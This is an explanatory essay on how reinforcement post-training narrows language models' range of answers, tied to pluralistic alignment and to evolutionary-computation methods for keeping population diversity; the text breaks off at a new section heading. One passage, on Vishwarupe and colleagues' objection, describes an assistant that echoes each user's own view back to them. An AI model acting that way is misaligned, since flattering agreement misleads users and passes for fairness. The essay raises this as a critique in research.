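# Reinforcement post-training, the loss of behavioural variety in language models, and pluralistic alignment

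## What post-training does and what pluralism asks of a model

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Developers build one in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) over trillions of tokens of text, which produces the base model. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers give it good answers to imitate, then adjust it so that it is more likely to produce answers that people or automatic checkers score highly. Pluralistic alignment research studies how language models can serve people whose values differ.

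Reasonable people disagree about whether someone should turn down a good job abroad to stay near ageing parents. In a hypothetical example with invented counts, a researcher asks a base model this question a hundred times and sorts the replies by the advice they contain. Forty advise staying, thirty advise going, twenty suggest going for a fixed term, and ten leave the decision to the whole family. When the researcher asks the post-trained version of the same model a hundred times, the counts, in the same order, are 90, 6, 3 and 1.

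Post-training, and especially the reinforcement learning in it, may take away the range of answers, viewpoints and approaches that a model needs to serve people who disagree. The counts alone are not enough to tell whether it does. The model may no longer be able to give the three rarer kinds of advice, or it may still give them if a user asks. The shift toward "stay" may also have happened earlier in training, before any reinforcement learning.

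### From base model to assistant

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on post-training, compares a base model with a post-trained one. Given the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base model Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush and then continues with text about executive orders, plant breeders' rights and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, gives the name and the dates of office in two sentences. Some of a base model's variety is irrelevant text like Llama's continuation, and losing it does no harm.

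Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People or other models write answers to a set of prompts, and training raises the probability of each token in those answers. According to Lambert, this stage mostly teaches the question-and-answer format and the basics of following instructions.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model using people's comparisons of outputs. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) established the usual method at OpenAI in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which introduced a model called InstructGPT. They hired 40 contractors and ran SFT on about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked alternative outputs on a set of 33,000 prompts, and the team used the rankings to fit a reward model, a second network that gives any answer a score. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model,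 is that the chance of a rater preferring one answer to another depends only on the gap between the two scores. A gap of 0 means a 50 per cent chance, a gap of 1 means 73 per cent, and a 55–45 split among raters becomes a gap of 0.2. The score doesn't show which raters preferred which answer. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure fits the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers.

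In the last step an algorithm samples answers from the model, scores them, and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement, and text far from anything it was fitted to can fool it, so developers charge the model for moving away from its starting point. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

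where x is a prompt, y an answer, r the reward, π the model in training and π_ref a frozen reference model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) over answers drawn from π; it is zero when the two models agree. The number β is the KL coefficient, and a larger one keeps the model closer to the reference. In the job example, the move from 40-30-20-10 to 90-6-3-1 has a divergence of 0.55 if one counts only the kind of advice. With a coefficient of 1 that move costs 0.55 units of reward. With a coefficient of 0.04 it costs about 0.02.

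The meaning of β varies between papers. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) uses the same objective but puts 1/β in front of the KL term, so a larger β weakens the penalty. "KL coefficient" is the safer name because it means the number that multiplies the penalty, whatever the notation.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for penalising a model as it moves away from a reference model. The penalty keeps the model's outputs in the range where the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety by preventing a collapse onto single high-reward answers. But the reference in that paper is the model after SFT, as is common. If SFT has made an answer rare, the penalty does nothing to make it more common again.

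Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, optimises the same objective without a separate reward model or sampling during training. The optimal model under this objective determines the reward, up to a constant for each prompt. One can therefore write the reward in terms of the ratio π/π_ref, substitute it into the Bradley–Terry formula, and fit the model directly to pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, more strongly when the model currently ranks the pair incorrectly.

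Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) returns to sampling but does not use human judgements. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name, keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer, for example against the known solution to a mathematics problem.

A common algorithm for this stage is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It samples a group of answers to each question. To weight each answer, it subtracts the group's average reward from the answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of training-data detection, used groups of eight. If two of the eight answers are correct, each correct answer gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing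 from the question. Correct answers to the same question get the same weight even if they use different methods.

GRPO and RLVR can each be used without the other. *DeepSeekMath* used GRPO with a learned reward model, 64 samples per question and a KL coefficient of 0.04, while *Tulu 3* used RLVR with an older algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimisation).

Developers order the stages differently. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists open models with a released checkpoint for each stage. Among them, OLMo 2 7B went from SFT to DPO to RLVR, whereas Apertus 1.5 8B went from SFT to reinforcement learning, then DPO, then a final alignment stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes several routes from one base model, including RL-Zero, which applies RLVR directly without SFT. A gap between a base model and a finished assistant could come from any stage, so attributing it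 to reinforcement learning requires the intermediate checkpoints or a run that skips the other stages. Some base models have also already been trained on the kinds of data used in post-training. Ettinger and colleagues put instruction data and written-out reasoning into the middle phase of base training to prepare the model for later stages.

### Three kinds of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three things people might mean when they ask a model to be pluralistic.

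An Overton-pluralistic reply covers every reasonable answer to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, a political science term for the range of ideas that a public finds acceptable. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. A reply to the job question might be: "Some people would stay, because they see care for parents as a duty. Others would go, because the chance may not return and parents often want their children to take such chances. Going for a fixed term is a common compromise, and many families would decide together."

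Steerable pluralism is a model's ability to answer from a particular perspective when asked. For example, a user deciding whether to leave their parents for a job might ask for an answer that puts filial duty first. The model could reply, "You should stay, because your parents looked after you when you could not look after yourself, and a salary does not change what you owe them."

Distributional pluralism requires a model, over many replies, to give each answer as often as a stated population would. If 55 per cent of the population would stay, about 55 in a hundred replies should be "I would stay", though any single reply may give only one answer.

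A model can have any two of these and lack the third:

- Without Overton pluralism: the model gives a bare "stay" or "go" at the population's rates and argues either side on request, but no single reply ever lays out the spread of views.
- Without distributional pluralism: it lays out every view in an open reply and argues any side on request, yet picks "stay" a hundred times out of a hundred when the user demands one word.
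- Without steerable pluralism: it surveys the views fairly and matches the poll when it has to choose, but a request for the filial-duty case brings back the survey, or a caricature.

The last two cases have to rely on a switch between open replies and one-word choices because, as Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge, Overton and distributional pluralism can conflict. On the same prompt, a model cannot include every view in each reply and also give single views at the rates they occur in the population.

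The three kinds of pluralism also suit different tasks. Overton pluralism suits advice, but it risks false balance if too wide a range of views is treated as reasonable. Steerable pluralism suits writing assistance and personalisation, but someone must decide which perspectives to allow, and broad labels encourage stereotypes. Distributional pluralism suits simulating survey respondents. It requires a target population, which a general-purpose assistant does not obviously have, and the model will express common harmful opinions as often as people in that population hold them.

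A narrow default is not always a fault. Dierking and colleagues give the example of an assistant that suggests recipes with animal products until it learns that the user is vegan. They distinguish default collapse, in which a model concentrates on one perspective when the prompt specifies none, from steerability loss, in which instructions to take another perspective stop working. A model can show either one without the other.

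Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, object to the whole scheme because an assistant that agrees with whoever is talking to it could look pluralistic across a population while each user gets only their own view back. The objection applies to steerable and distributional pluralism. It is weaker against Overton pluralism within a single reply, because a reply that sets out the other reasonable views does more than echo the user.

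### Where variety is an error

Rafailov and colleagues mention a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should be able to recognise it, but nobody wants the model to assert it in half of its answers on the subject. Applying distributional pluralism to questions of fact would require the model to assert it that often.

*Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) sorts tasks by purpose. A model should answer factual questions consistently. It should also apply safety rules consistently, because a safeguard that fails on one attempt in twenty is broken. Its responses should vary in most creative work and when representing groups, cultures and values. One prompt can require both consistency and variety. When asked how to manage severe chronic pain, a model should give the same drug interactions and dosage limits every time, but still offer a wide range of treatments.

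Problem solving is harder to classify. Dhingra groups reasoning with the factual tasks and treats divergent chains of reasoning as a source of error, but differences in wording or code style as harmless. Sorensen and colleagues list writing mathematical proofs among the settings where several approaches help. Much depends on whether the answers are checked. If a checker rejects failures, a model can try five strategies and the four that fail do little harm. A bad strategy does more harm when a user reads only one answer and cannot check it.

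### The behavioural repertoire

A model therefore needs a repertoire of stances, stories and strategies to draw on. The term comes from evolutionary robotics, which develops robot controllers by repeated variation and selection. In *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot*, Cully and Mouret (2013) evolved several hundred simple controllers for a six-legged robot in a single run, each of which took the robot to a different spot. Their algorithm kept the turning gaits that an ordinary search for a straight walk would discard, because a gait that is poor for walking straight may be good for turning left.

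In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), Cully, Clune and colleagues used a larger stock of behaviours to help a robot cope with damage. In simulation, they filled a map with about 13,000 gaits, each the best the search had found for one pattern of leg use. Then they damaged the real robot by shortening a leg, cutting power to it, or removing one or two legs. The robot tried a promising gait from the map, measured its speed, revised its predictions for similar gaits, and tried again. It typically found a working gait in about a minute, after eight trials. The standard hand-designed gait moved the intact robot at 0.24 metres per second and the damaged one at about 0.04. Cully and colleagues call their collection a "behavior-performance map". *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery* (2016) builds its collections with the same kind of algorithm, MAP-Elites, and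 calls them repertoires.

A language model's behavioural repertoire is the set of distinct, usable behaviours it can produce, by default or on request. The analogy with the robot is limited because the robot's gaits are stored in separate slots, so improving one doesn't change the others, whereas a language model's behaviours share the same weights, so training on one can alter the rest. The robot could also test a gait by measuring its speed, but there is no comparable measure of whether a stance suits a user. The danger of selecting too hard applies to both. Researchers in evolutionary computation call it premature convergence, which happens when a population becomes nearly identical before the search has explored the alternatives.

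### Measures of variety

To measure how much of a repertoire is left, a researcher must first decide what counts as one behaviour. A mode is one distinct kind of answer, such as a stance or a solution strategy, so two wordings of the same advice belong to the same mode. The job example has four modes, and the usual measures have the following values for it.

| Measure | Base model (40-30-20-10) | Post-trained model (90-6-3-1) |
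|---|---|---|
| Number of modes seen | 4 | 4 |
| Entropy, in bits | 1.85 | 0.60 |
| Effective number of modes | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| Pairwise diversity | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Mean embedding distance | 0.31 | 0.16 |

Entropy is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of replies in mode i. It is zero when every reply belongs to one mode and 2 bits when four modes are equally common. The effective number of modes, 2 raised to the entropy, is the number of equally common modes that would give the same entropy. Some researchers use 1/Σ pᵢ² instead, which gives 3.3 and 1.2 here. Pairwise diversity, 1 − Σ pᵢ², is the probability that two random replies belong to different modes. It depends mostly on the common modes and changes little when a rare one disappears, which is a problem if the rare one is a minority's view.

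All of these figures depend on how the researcher sorts the replies. If the researcher merges "go" with "go for a fixed term", the base model's pairwise diversity falls from 0.70 to 0.58, although no reply has changed. Entropy over tokens doesn't require sorting, but it also counts differences in wording, so a model that gives one piece of advice in fifty wordings can score high.

Measuring embedding distance also doesn't require sorting the replies. A separate network turns each reply into a list of numbers, its embedding, and the researcher averages the distance between pairs. The table uses assumed distances of 0.1 between replies in the same mode and 0.4 between replies in different modes. But a model that always advises staying could match the base model's average of 0.31 just by telling a different family story each time. Two replies that give opposite advice in similar words can also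 have close embeddings.

The measures in the table can't distinguish a sensible minority view from the calendar trivia in Lambert's example, and they don't test what the model does on request or compare it with any population. If the people the model should represent split 10-20-30-40 over the same four options, their entropy equals the base model's, even though different options are common in each distribution. Sorensen and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon distance to compare a model with a population. With base-2 logarithms, it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap, and here it is 0.39.

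For problems with a checkable answer, the usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k samples is correct. Suppose one model has a 30 per cent chance of solving each of ten problems on any try, and another always solves five of them and never the other five. With one try per problem, the second model scores higher, 50 per cent to 30. With ten tries, the first reaches 97 per cent and the second stays at 50. So pass@k can show that a model is able to solve problems it often fails on a single try. But it counts ten copies of one solution the same as ten different solutions, and with a large k it also credits lucky guesses. It can't be used for the job question, because no program can mark one of the four kinds of advice as correct.

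## Theory: how evolving populations lose variety and what preserves it

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions and repeatedly copies the better ones with random changes. Post-training resembles it in one respect, since both score a set of samples and make the high scorers more common. Researchers in evolutionary computation, the older field, have worked out in some detail why variety disappears under this kind of selection and what preserves it.

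Eiben and Schoenauer, in *Evolutionary Computing*, give the general scheme:

1. Create a population of random candidates, for example strings of bits that each encode a design.
2. Score each candidate. The score is its fitness.
3. Select parents, giving fitter candidates better odds.
4. Make offspring by mutation, which changes one parent at random, or by recombination, which mixes two.
5. Score the offspring, let them replace some of the old candidates, and return to step 3.

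Selection reduces the population's variety, and mutation and recombination add to it. Selection that is too strong causes premature convergence. The algorithm then still has to score every candidate, but it may do no better than a search that improves a single candidate, as Sudholt (2018) notes in *The Benefits of Population Diversity in Evolutionary Algorithms*.

### Selection and drift

Tournament selection, the most widely used rule according to Eiben and Schoenauer, draws a few candidates at random and makes the best of them a parent. Suppose each tournament has two entrants and 1 candidate in 100 is of a fitter type. A parent is of the fitter type unless both entrants are less fit, so the type's expected share after one generation is 1 − 0.99², or about 2 per cent. If we ignore mutation and chance, the share passes 50 per cent in the seventh generation and 99 per cent in the ninth.

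A tournament compares only ranks, so a type that is slightly fitter spreads as fast as one that is twice as fit. Under proportional selection, an older rule, a candidate's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its fitness. A type that is 10 per cent fitter takes about 96 generations to go from 1 to 99 per cent of the population, and a type that is twice as fit takes about 13.

Variety also disappears when no type is better than another. The standard description of this is the Wright–Fisher model from population genetics. Each generation has M members, and each new member is a copy of a random member of the previous generation. If k of the M members belong to some type, the number of that type in the next generation follows a binomial distribution with M draws and probability k/M.

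*Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) applies the model to text that language models generate and later learn from. A type with share p has the same expected share in the next generation, with variance p(1 − p)/M, but it disappears in a single generation with probability (1 − p)^M. For a type with a 10 per cent share, this probability is 35 per cent when M is 10 and about 1 in 38,000 when M is 100. Without mutation a lost type can't return, so eventually only one type is left.

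The chance that a given type is the one left equals its starting share, k/M. Its expected share stays at k/M throughout, and because its final share is either 1 or 0, the expected final share is the probability that it takes over. If the four kinds of advice in the job example were equally fit types in a population of 100, "stay" would take over in 40 per cent of runs and "let the family decide" in 10 per cent.

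Pairwise diversity falls by a factor of 1 − 1/M per generation on average. To see why, draw two members of the new generation at random, allowing the same member twice. With probability 1/M they are the same member and can't differ. Otherwise they are copies of two independent draws from the previous generation, which differ as often as any two draws from it did. After t generations the expected diversity is therefore

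$$\mathbb{E}[H_t]=H_0\left(1-\tfrac{1}{M}\right)^{t}$$

The job example starts at 0.70 and falls to 0.35 after 69 generations in a population of 100, or after about seven in a population of 10.

A single run that ends with one type could result from either selection or drift, but repeated runs can distinguish them. Under strong selection, the same type takes over in nearly every run, while under drift alone, each type takes over in a fraction of runs about equal to its starting share of the population.

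A small inflow from outside is enough to stop the loss of variety. In *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, Gilestro (2026) adds m samples from a fixed outside source to each generation. As long as m is small compared with the rest of the population, diversity settles at about 2m/(2m + 1) of the source's diversity. One outside sample per generation keeps two thirds of it and ten keep 95 per cent, however large the population is. These figures measure pairwise diversity, which mostly reflects common types, and keeping rare types takes far more outside samples. A type that makes up 1 in 10,000 of the source has only a 63 per cent chance of appearing in a batch of 10,000 outside samples.

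Gilestro also retrained an image-generating network on its own output. The output fell from thirty modes to one within fifteen generations, faster than expected from drift alone, because the network also exaggerated whatever was already common. When about 10 per cent of each generation's training data was real, all thirty modes remained.

### Three reasons to keep variety

People want variety in a population for different reasons, and a method that serves one may fail another. *Evolutionary Landscape and Management of Population Diversity* (Bhattacharya, 2015) distinguishes two. The first is to help a search escape a poor optimum, a solution that no small change improves although much better ones exist elsewhere. For this purpose, the population can converge once it has found the best solution. The second is to keep several equally good optima in the population so that someone can choose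 between them.

Another aim is to keep useful types that score lower, such as the turning gaits in the walking-robot repertoires. This matters for a minority's view when the average rater likes it slightly less than the majority's, because preserving variety only among answers that score equally would not protect it.

### Two equal peaks

Evolving populations find it hard to keep several optima, even when the optima are equally good. Much of the theory in Sudholt's survey concerns TwoMax, a deliberately simple test problem. A candidate is a string of n bits, and its fitness is the number of ones or the number of zeros, whichever is larger. A 30-bit string with 22 ones has fitness 22, and so does one with 22 zeros. The two optima, all ones and all zeros, have equal fitness and differ in every bit.

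The plain algorithm keeps M strings. At each step it copies a random one and flips each bit of the copy with probability 1/n. If the copy is then at least as fit as the worst string, it replaces one of the worst strings. The table lists what theorists have proved about this algorithm and several modified versions for large n.

| Added rule | Population size M | Does the algorithm find both peaks? |
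|---|---|---|
| None | Well below n/log n | Almost never; expected time of order nⁿ steps or more |
| No two identical strings | Well below √n | Almost never; order nⁿ⁻¹ or more |
| No two strings of equal fitness | Up to any fixed power of n | Almost never; exponential in n |
| Deterministic crowding | Up to any fixed power of n | With probability at least 1 − 2^(1−M), in order M n log n steps |
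| Fitness sharing | 3 or more | Yes, in expected order M n log n steps |
| Clearing, one winner per niche | n²/4 or more, up to a fixed power of n | Yes, in expected order M n log n steps |

The plain algorithm fails because one side reaches its peak first and takes over, even though the two peaks are equally good. About 37 per cent of copies have no flipped bits, so the first string to reach a peak soon has duplicates. These replace the worst strings, including those still climbing the other side. Once the other side's strings are gone, only a mutation that flips all n bits can reach the other peak, and its probability is n⁻ⁿ.

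Banning identical strings does not prevent this. The all-zeros string can appear only once, but the n strings that differ from it in one bit fill the population instead.

If no two members of the population may have equal fitness, a string with 25 ones and a string with 25 zeros compete for a single place. Once one side reaches its peak, it can fill the places below with downhill mutations, which are more common than the uphill ones the other side still needs. The population can't store both peaks, since they have the same fitness. The theorem therefore counts a run as successful if the population and the newest offspring together contain both, but even then runs almost never succeed.

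Deterministic crowding lets each offspring replace only its own parent, so a population of M strings consists of M separate lineages. The lineages cannot replace one another, but nothing pushes them towards different peaks. Each lineage is equally likely to end at either of the two peaks, so the chance that they all end at the same one is 2^(1−M). The algorithm therefore finds both peaks half the time with two strings and 99.8 per cent of the time with ten.

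### Fitness sharing, clearing and islands

Fitness sharing does push candidates apart, by making similar ones divide their score:

$$f'(x)=\frac{f(x)}{\sum_{y\in P}\mathrm{sh}(x,y)},\qquad \mathrm{sh}(x,y)=\max\left\{0,\;1-\left(\frac{d(x,y)}{\sigma}\right)^{\alpha}\right\}$$

Here f is the original fitness, P the population and d a distance between candidates. The sharing distance σ sets how close two candidates must be to count as similar, and α, usually 1, sets how quickly the effect fades with distance. Ten identical candidates with no others nearby each get a tenth of their original fitness.

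The formula determines how many candidates each peak keeps. Suppose the peaks are farther apart than σ and the candidates on each one are nearly identical. If peak i has height hᵢ and Nᵢ candidates, each of them has a shared fitness of hᵢ/Nᵢ. Selection moves candidates toward peaks where this figure is high and stops doing so when it is the same everywhere. At that equilibrium

$$N_i=M\,\frac{h_i}{\sum_j h_j}$$

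so the size of each group, or niche, is proportional to the height of its peak. With 100 candidates and heights of 100, 60 and 40, the niches hold 50, 30 and 20 candidates, each with a shared fitness of 2. If chance moves the numbers to 60, 25 and 15, the shared fitnesses become 1.7, 2.4 and 2.7, and selection pushes the numbers back.

Lower peaks therefore survive, but how many candidates each one keeps depends on the scoring scale. Adding 100 to every height leaves the ranking unchanged but changes the niche sizes to 40, 32 and 28. In the original example, a peak of height 1 would be allotted about half a candidate, so its niche would soon disappear.

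On TwoMax, fitness sharing works with three or more strings if the distance is the difference in the number of ones and σ is n/2. Even when every string starts on the same side, so many eventually gather near the top that the least fit string gains shared fitness by moving away. It goes back down the slope and climbs the other side. With only two strings, more than half of runs end with both on one peak, which is a worse result than with the crowding method. If two offspring are made at a time instead of one, almost every run with two strings reaches that state. When a cluster produces many offspring at once, the shared fitness of all its members drops together, and the whole cluster can die out.

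Clearing is stricter than sharing because only the best candidate or best few in each niche keep their fitness, and the rest get zero. Those with zero fitness then drift at random, since no change can make them worse off, and one of them may reach the other slope. The proof requires a large population, at least 225 strings when n is 30 and each niche has one winner. But clearing also works when the two slopes differ in steepness, whereas the analysis of sharing depends on the absolute fitness values.

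Island models divide the population into groups that evolve separately and occasionally exchange candidates. Sudholt describes an artificial problem with a series of choices between two directions that look equally good at first, although only one leads to the best solution. A single population drifts in one direction at each choice and eventually gets one wrong, as do separate populations that never exchange candidates. When islands exchange candidates, about half get each choice right, and migrants from them can replace the candidates on islands that are stuck.

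The exchanges have to be rare. In the proof they occur every n^(5/3) steps, or every 100,000 steps for a string of 1,000 bits. In a second problem, finding a route that uses every edge of a network once, frequent exchange removes most of the benefit, because the first island to settle on an option spreads it to the others before they have settled on their own.

The TwoMax results show that an algorithm has to enforce variety at the level that matters. A population can consist entirely of different strings and still sit on one hill, just as differently worded answers can all give the same advice. Which level matters depends on the problem. The ranking of the methods reverses on Balance, a changing problem in which small, easy gains lead into traps. Crowding fails there because each lineage falls into a trap separately. The ban on equal fitness, which is useless on TwoMax, succeeds on Balance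 with a population of roughly n. Under the ban, a trap can hold only one string per fitness value, so once it is full, other strings can make progress elsewhere.

### Novelty search

All of these methods still use the original score, which is a problem if the score leads away from the solution. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), Lehman and Stanley evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through mazes. The ordinary fitness function gave higher scores to robots that finished closer to the goal. But the mazes had dead ends near the goal, and the route that worked led away from it at first.

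Their alternative, novelty search, uses the goal only to decide when to stop. It describes each robot's behaviour by its final position and scores the behaviour by its average distance from the k most similar ones:

$$\rho(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{dist}(x,\mu_i)$$

The neighbours μᵢ come from the current population and from an archive of earlier behaviours. A behaviour enters the archive if its novelty exceeds a threshold when it first appears. The archive discourages the population from returning to behaviours it has already explored. Selection then works as usual, with ρ in place of fitness.

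In the harder maze, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs, compared with 3 of 40 for the ordinary fitness function and 4 of 40 for random selection. In an easier maze, both novelty search and the fitness function always succeeded, but novelty search took an average of 18,274 evaluations and the fitness function took 56,334. Lehman and Stanley also evolved controllers for a simulated two-legged robot. Novelty search rewarded a new way of falling over as readily as a good step, yet its controllers walked 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for controllers selected for distance.

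The fitness-based runs already included a method for preserving diversity. Both versions used NEAT, an algorithm for evolving neural networks that applies fitness sharing between networks of similar structure. But networks with different structures can drive into the same dead end, so this method preserved variety in structure without ensuring variety in behaviour.

The results depended on how the experimenters described behaviour. Recording 200 positions along the robot's path instead of one made no significant difference. Recording only the distance from the goal, which treats robots in different parts of the maze as identical, cut the successes to 11 of 40. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls, novelty search solved the maze in 5 of 100 runs, because the robot could reach endless new positions outside that didn't help it solve the maze. Searching with the fitness function succeeded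 in 2 of 100. Novelty search also doesn't tend to refine a solution after finding it, so Lehman and Stanley suggest finishing with ordinary optimisation.

### MAP-Elites

Novelty search is a way of escaping poor optima. MAP-Elites, the algorithm behind the 13,000 gaits of Cully and colleagues' damaged robot, has the further aim of keeping good solutions of many kinds, including kinds that score lower. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe it in full. The user chooses a performance measure and a few features, such as a robot's height and weight, and divides the range of each feature into intervals, which produces a grid of cells. The algorithm then works as follows:

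1. Generate some random solutions, measure their features and performance, and store the best one in each cell.
2. Pick a random occupied cell and make a changed copy of its solution.
3. Measure the copy's features to find its cell.
4. Store the copy if that cell is empty or the copy performs better than the current occupant. Otherwise discard it.
5. Return to step 2.

A solution competes only with others in its own cell, so a fast, light robot can't displace a slow, heavy one. Fitness sharing gives low scorers fewer places, but here each cell keeps its best solution, even if that solution scores far below those in other cells.

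Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on simulated soft robots, measuring performance by the distance each robot covered in ten seconds. Earlier evolutionary searches had rarely used the one stiff, bone-like material available, even after many attempts to encourage it. MAP-Elites divided the designs by proportion of bone and by body size, with 128 intervals for each. One run produced a smooth series of designs, from a fast, flexible, two-legged robot resembling a rabbit to a slow, heavy-shelled one resembling a turtle.

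MAP-Elites did not find a significantly faster robot than ordinary evolution did. In the cells that each method filled, its solutions were also significantly further from the best known for that cell, probably because it spread the same number of evaluations over far more cells. In another experiment, on networks that recognise patterns on an eight-pixel retina, it did better on every measure, including the performance of its best network. The ancestors of four of the final solutions in that experiment had moved through distant parts of the grid. Keeping lower-scoring types can therefore also help a search escape a poor optimum, because mediocre solutions of one kind can be steps toward excellent solutions of another. Mouret and Clune present all these figures as preliminary, and some of the soft-robot runs had not finished.

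The grid also limits what MAP-Elites can preserve. If two solutions differ only in a feature the user left out of the grid, they compete for the same cell and MAP-Elites keeps only one. The standard version also can't add new kinds of cells during a run.

### What variety costs

Fitness sharing, clearing and novelty search all need a way to measure the distance between candidates. Gabor, Belzner and Linnhoff-Popien (2018), in *Inheritance-Based Diversity Measures for Explicit Convergence Control in Evolutionary Algorithms*, point out that defining one is easy for lists of numbers but can be a complex engineering task for program code. Comparing every pair also takes a lot of computation, because 1,000 candidates form almost half a million pairs. They found that comparing each candidate with five random others worked nearly as well. They also propose measuring distance by how closely two candidates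 are related in the family tree, assuming that close relatives are similar. This requires no knowledge of the problem, but unrelated candidates can still behave alike.

Eiben and Schoenauer attribute 99 per cent of the computation in most practical problems to scoring candidates, and MAP-Elites has to score enough of them to fill and improve a whole grid. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, acknowledge how much computation this takes but argue that the best solutions in different cells often share many traits, which a search could exploit.

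Too much variety can also make recombination less useful. In Bhattacharya's example, two parents are close to different peaks, and their offspring tend to land between the peaks, near neither. The best level of diversity lies somewhere between uniform and highly varied, and she offers no general rule for finding it.

A population takes longer to cover every option than to find one. Sudholt studies a problem where the population must hold a bit string for each possible number of ones, from 0 to n. A simple algorithm takes on the order of n² log n steps, about n times as long as reaching a single peak. It spends most of that time producing offspring that duplicate what the population already has, because only parents at the edge of the covered range can extend it. Choosing parents more often from sparsely covered regions brings the time back down to the order of n log n.

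## Theory: why maximising reward concentrates a language model's answers

Types disappear from an evolving population because others are fitter or because finite sampling drops them by chance. Theorists have found close analogues of both processes in post-training. They have also found a cause that does not depend on the search process. When raters disagree, the exact optimum of the usual objective can be a model that nearly always gives the same answer.

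### Small gaps in reward, large gaps in probability

For a single prompt, define a distribution G by multiplying each answer's reference probability by an exponential of its reward:

$$G(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The constant Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β log(G(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. If we put this into the KL-penalised objective, the reference model cancels:

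$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,G)$$

Only the last term depends on π. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions agree, so the best possible model is G itself, known as a Gibbs distribution. For any two answers,

$$\frac{G(y_1)}{G(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

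Suppose 55 per cent of comparisons favour "stay" over "go". The base model serves as the reference and gives each answer half the time, and the KL coefficient β is 0.05. The Bradley–Terry reward gap is log(55/45), or about 0.2. Dividing the gap by β multiplies it by 20, so the optimal ratio of "stay" to "go" is (55/45)²⁰, or about 55 to 1. The model then answers "stay" 98 per cent of the time. Compared with an even split, this raises the expected reward by 0.097 and the KL penalty by only 0.030.

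The table gives the optimal percentage of "stay" for the same 55–45 raters.

| KL coefficient | Base model says "stay" 50% of the time | Base model says "stay" 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 23 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 27 |
| 0.1 | 88 | 65 |
| 0.05 | 98 | 93 |
| 0.04 | 99 | 97 |

The shift in the job example, from 40-30-20-10 to 90-6-3-1, doesn't need much agreement either. With a coefficient β of 0.04, the second distribution is the exact optimum if 52 to 53 per cent of comparisons favour "stay" over each alternative. The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

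A mode's weight also depends on how scores vary within it. At the optimum, the weight is proportional to the mode's reference share times the average of e^(r/β) over its answers, and a few high-scoring answers can dominate that average. Suppose two stances start at 50 per cent each, and every answer scores 0 except for one in a hundred of the first stance's answers, which scores 0.3. With β = 0.05, the first stance rises to 83 per cent, although its average score is only 0.003 higher. Any quirk of the reward model can produce such a gap, and so can typicality bias, which is raters' liking for familiar-sounding text.

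GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that training with this penalty amounts to reducing the divergence between the model and G, so a better optimiser brings the model closer to a concentrated target. At a coefficient of 0.001, which they give as an example of weak regularisation, a reward gap of 0.01 between two otherwise equally likely answers becomes a probability ratio of 22,000 to 1 in G. Reversing the direction of the KL penalty produces a different target that can be just as concentrated, although researchers often expect it to preserve variety.

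The paper's title is too sweeping when answers have equal rewards. The exponential factor in the ratio of their probabilities is then 1, so the optimum keeps the reference model's ratio. If one correct method is a thousand times more common than another in the reference model, it remains so at the optimum whatever the coefficient, but the objective didn't create that imbalance.

### Preference collapse and preference matching

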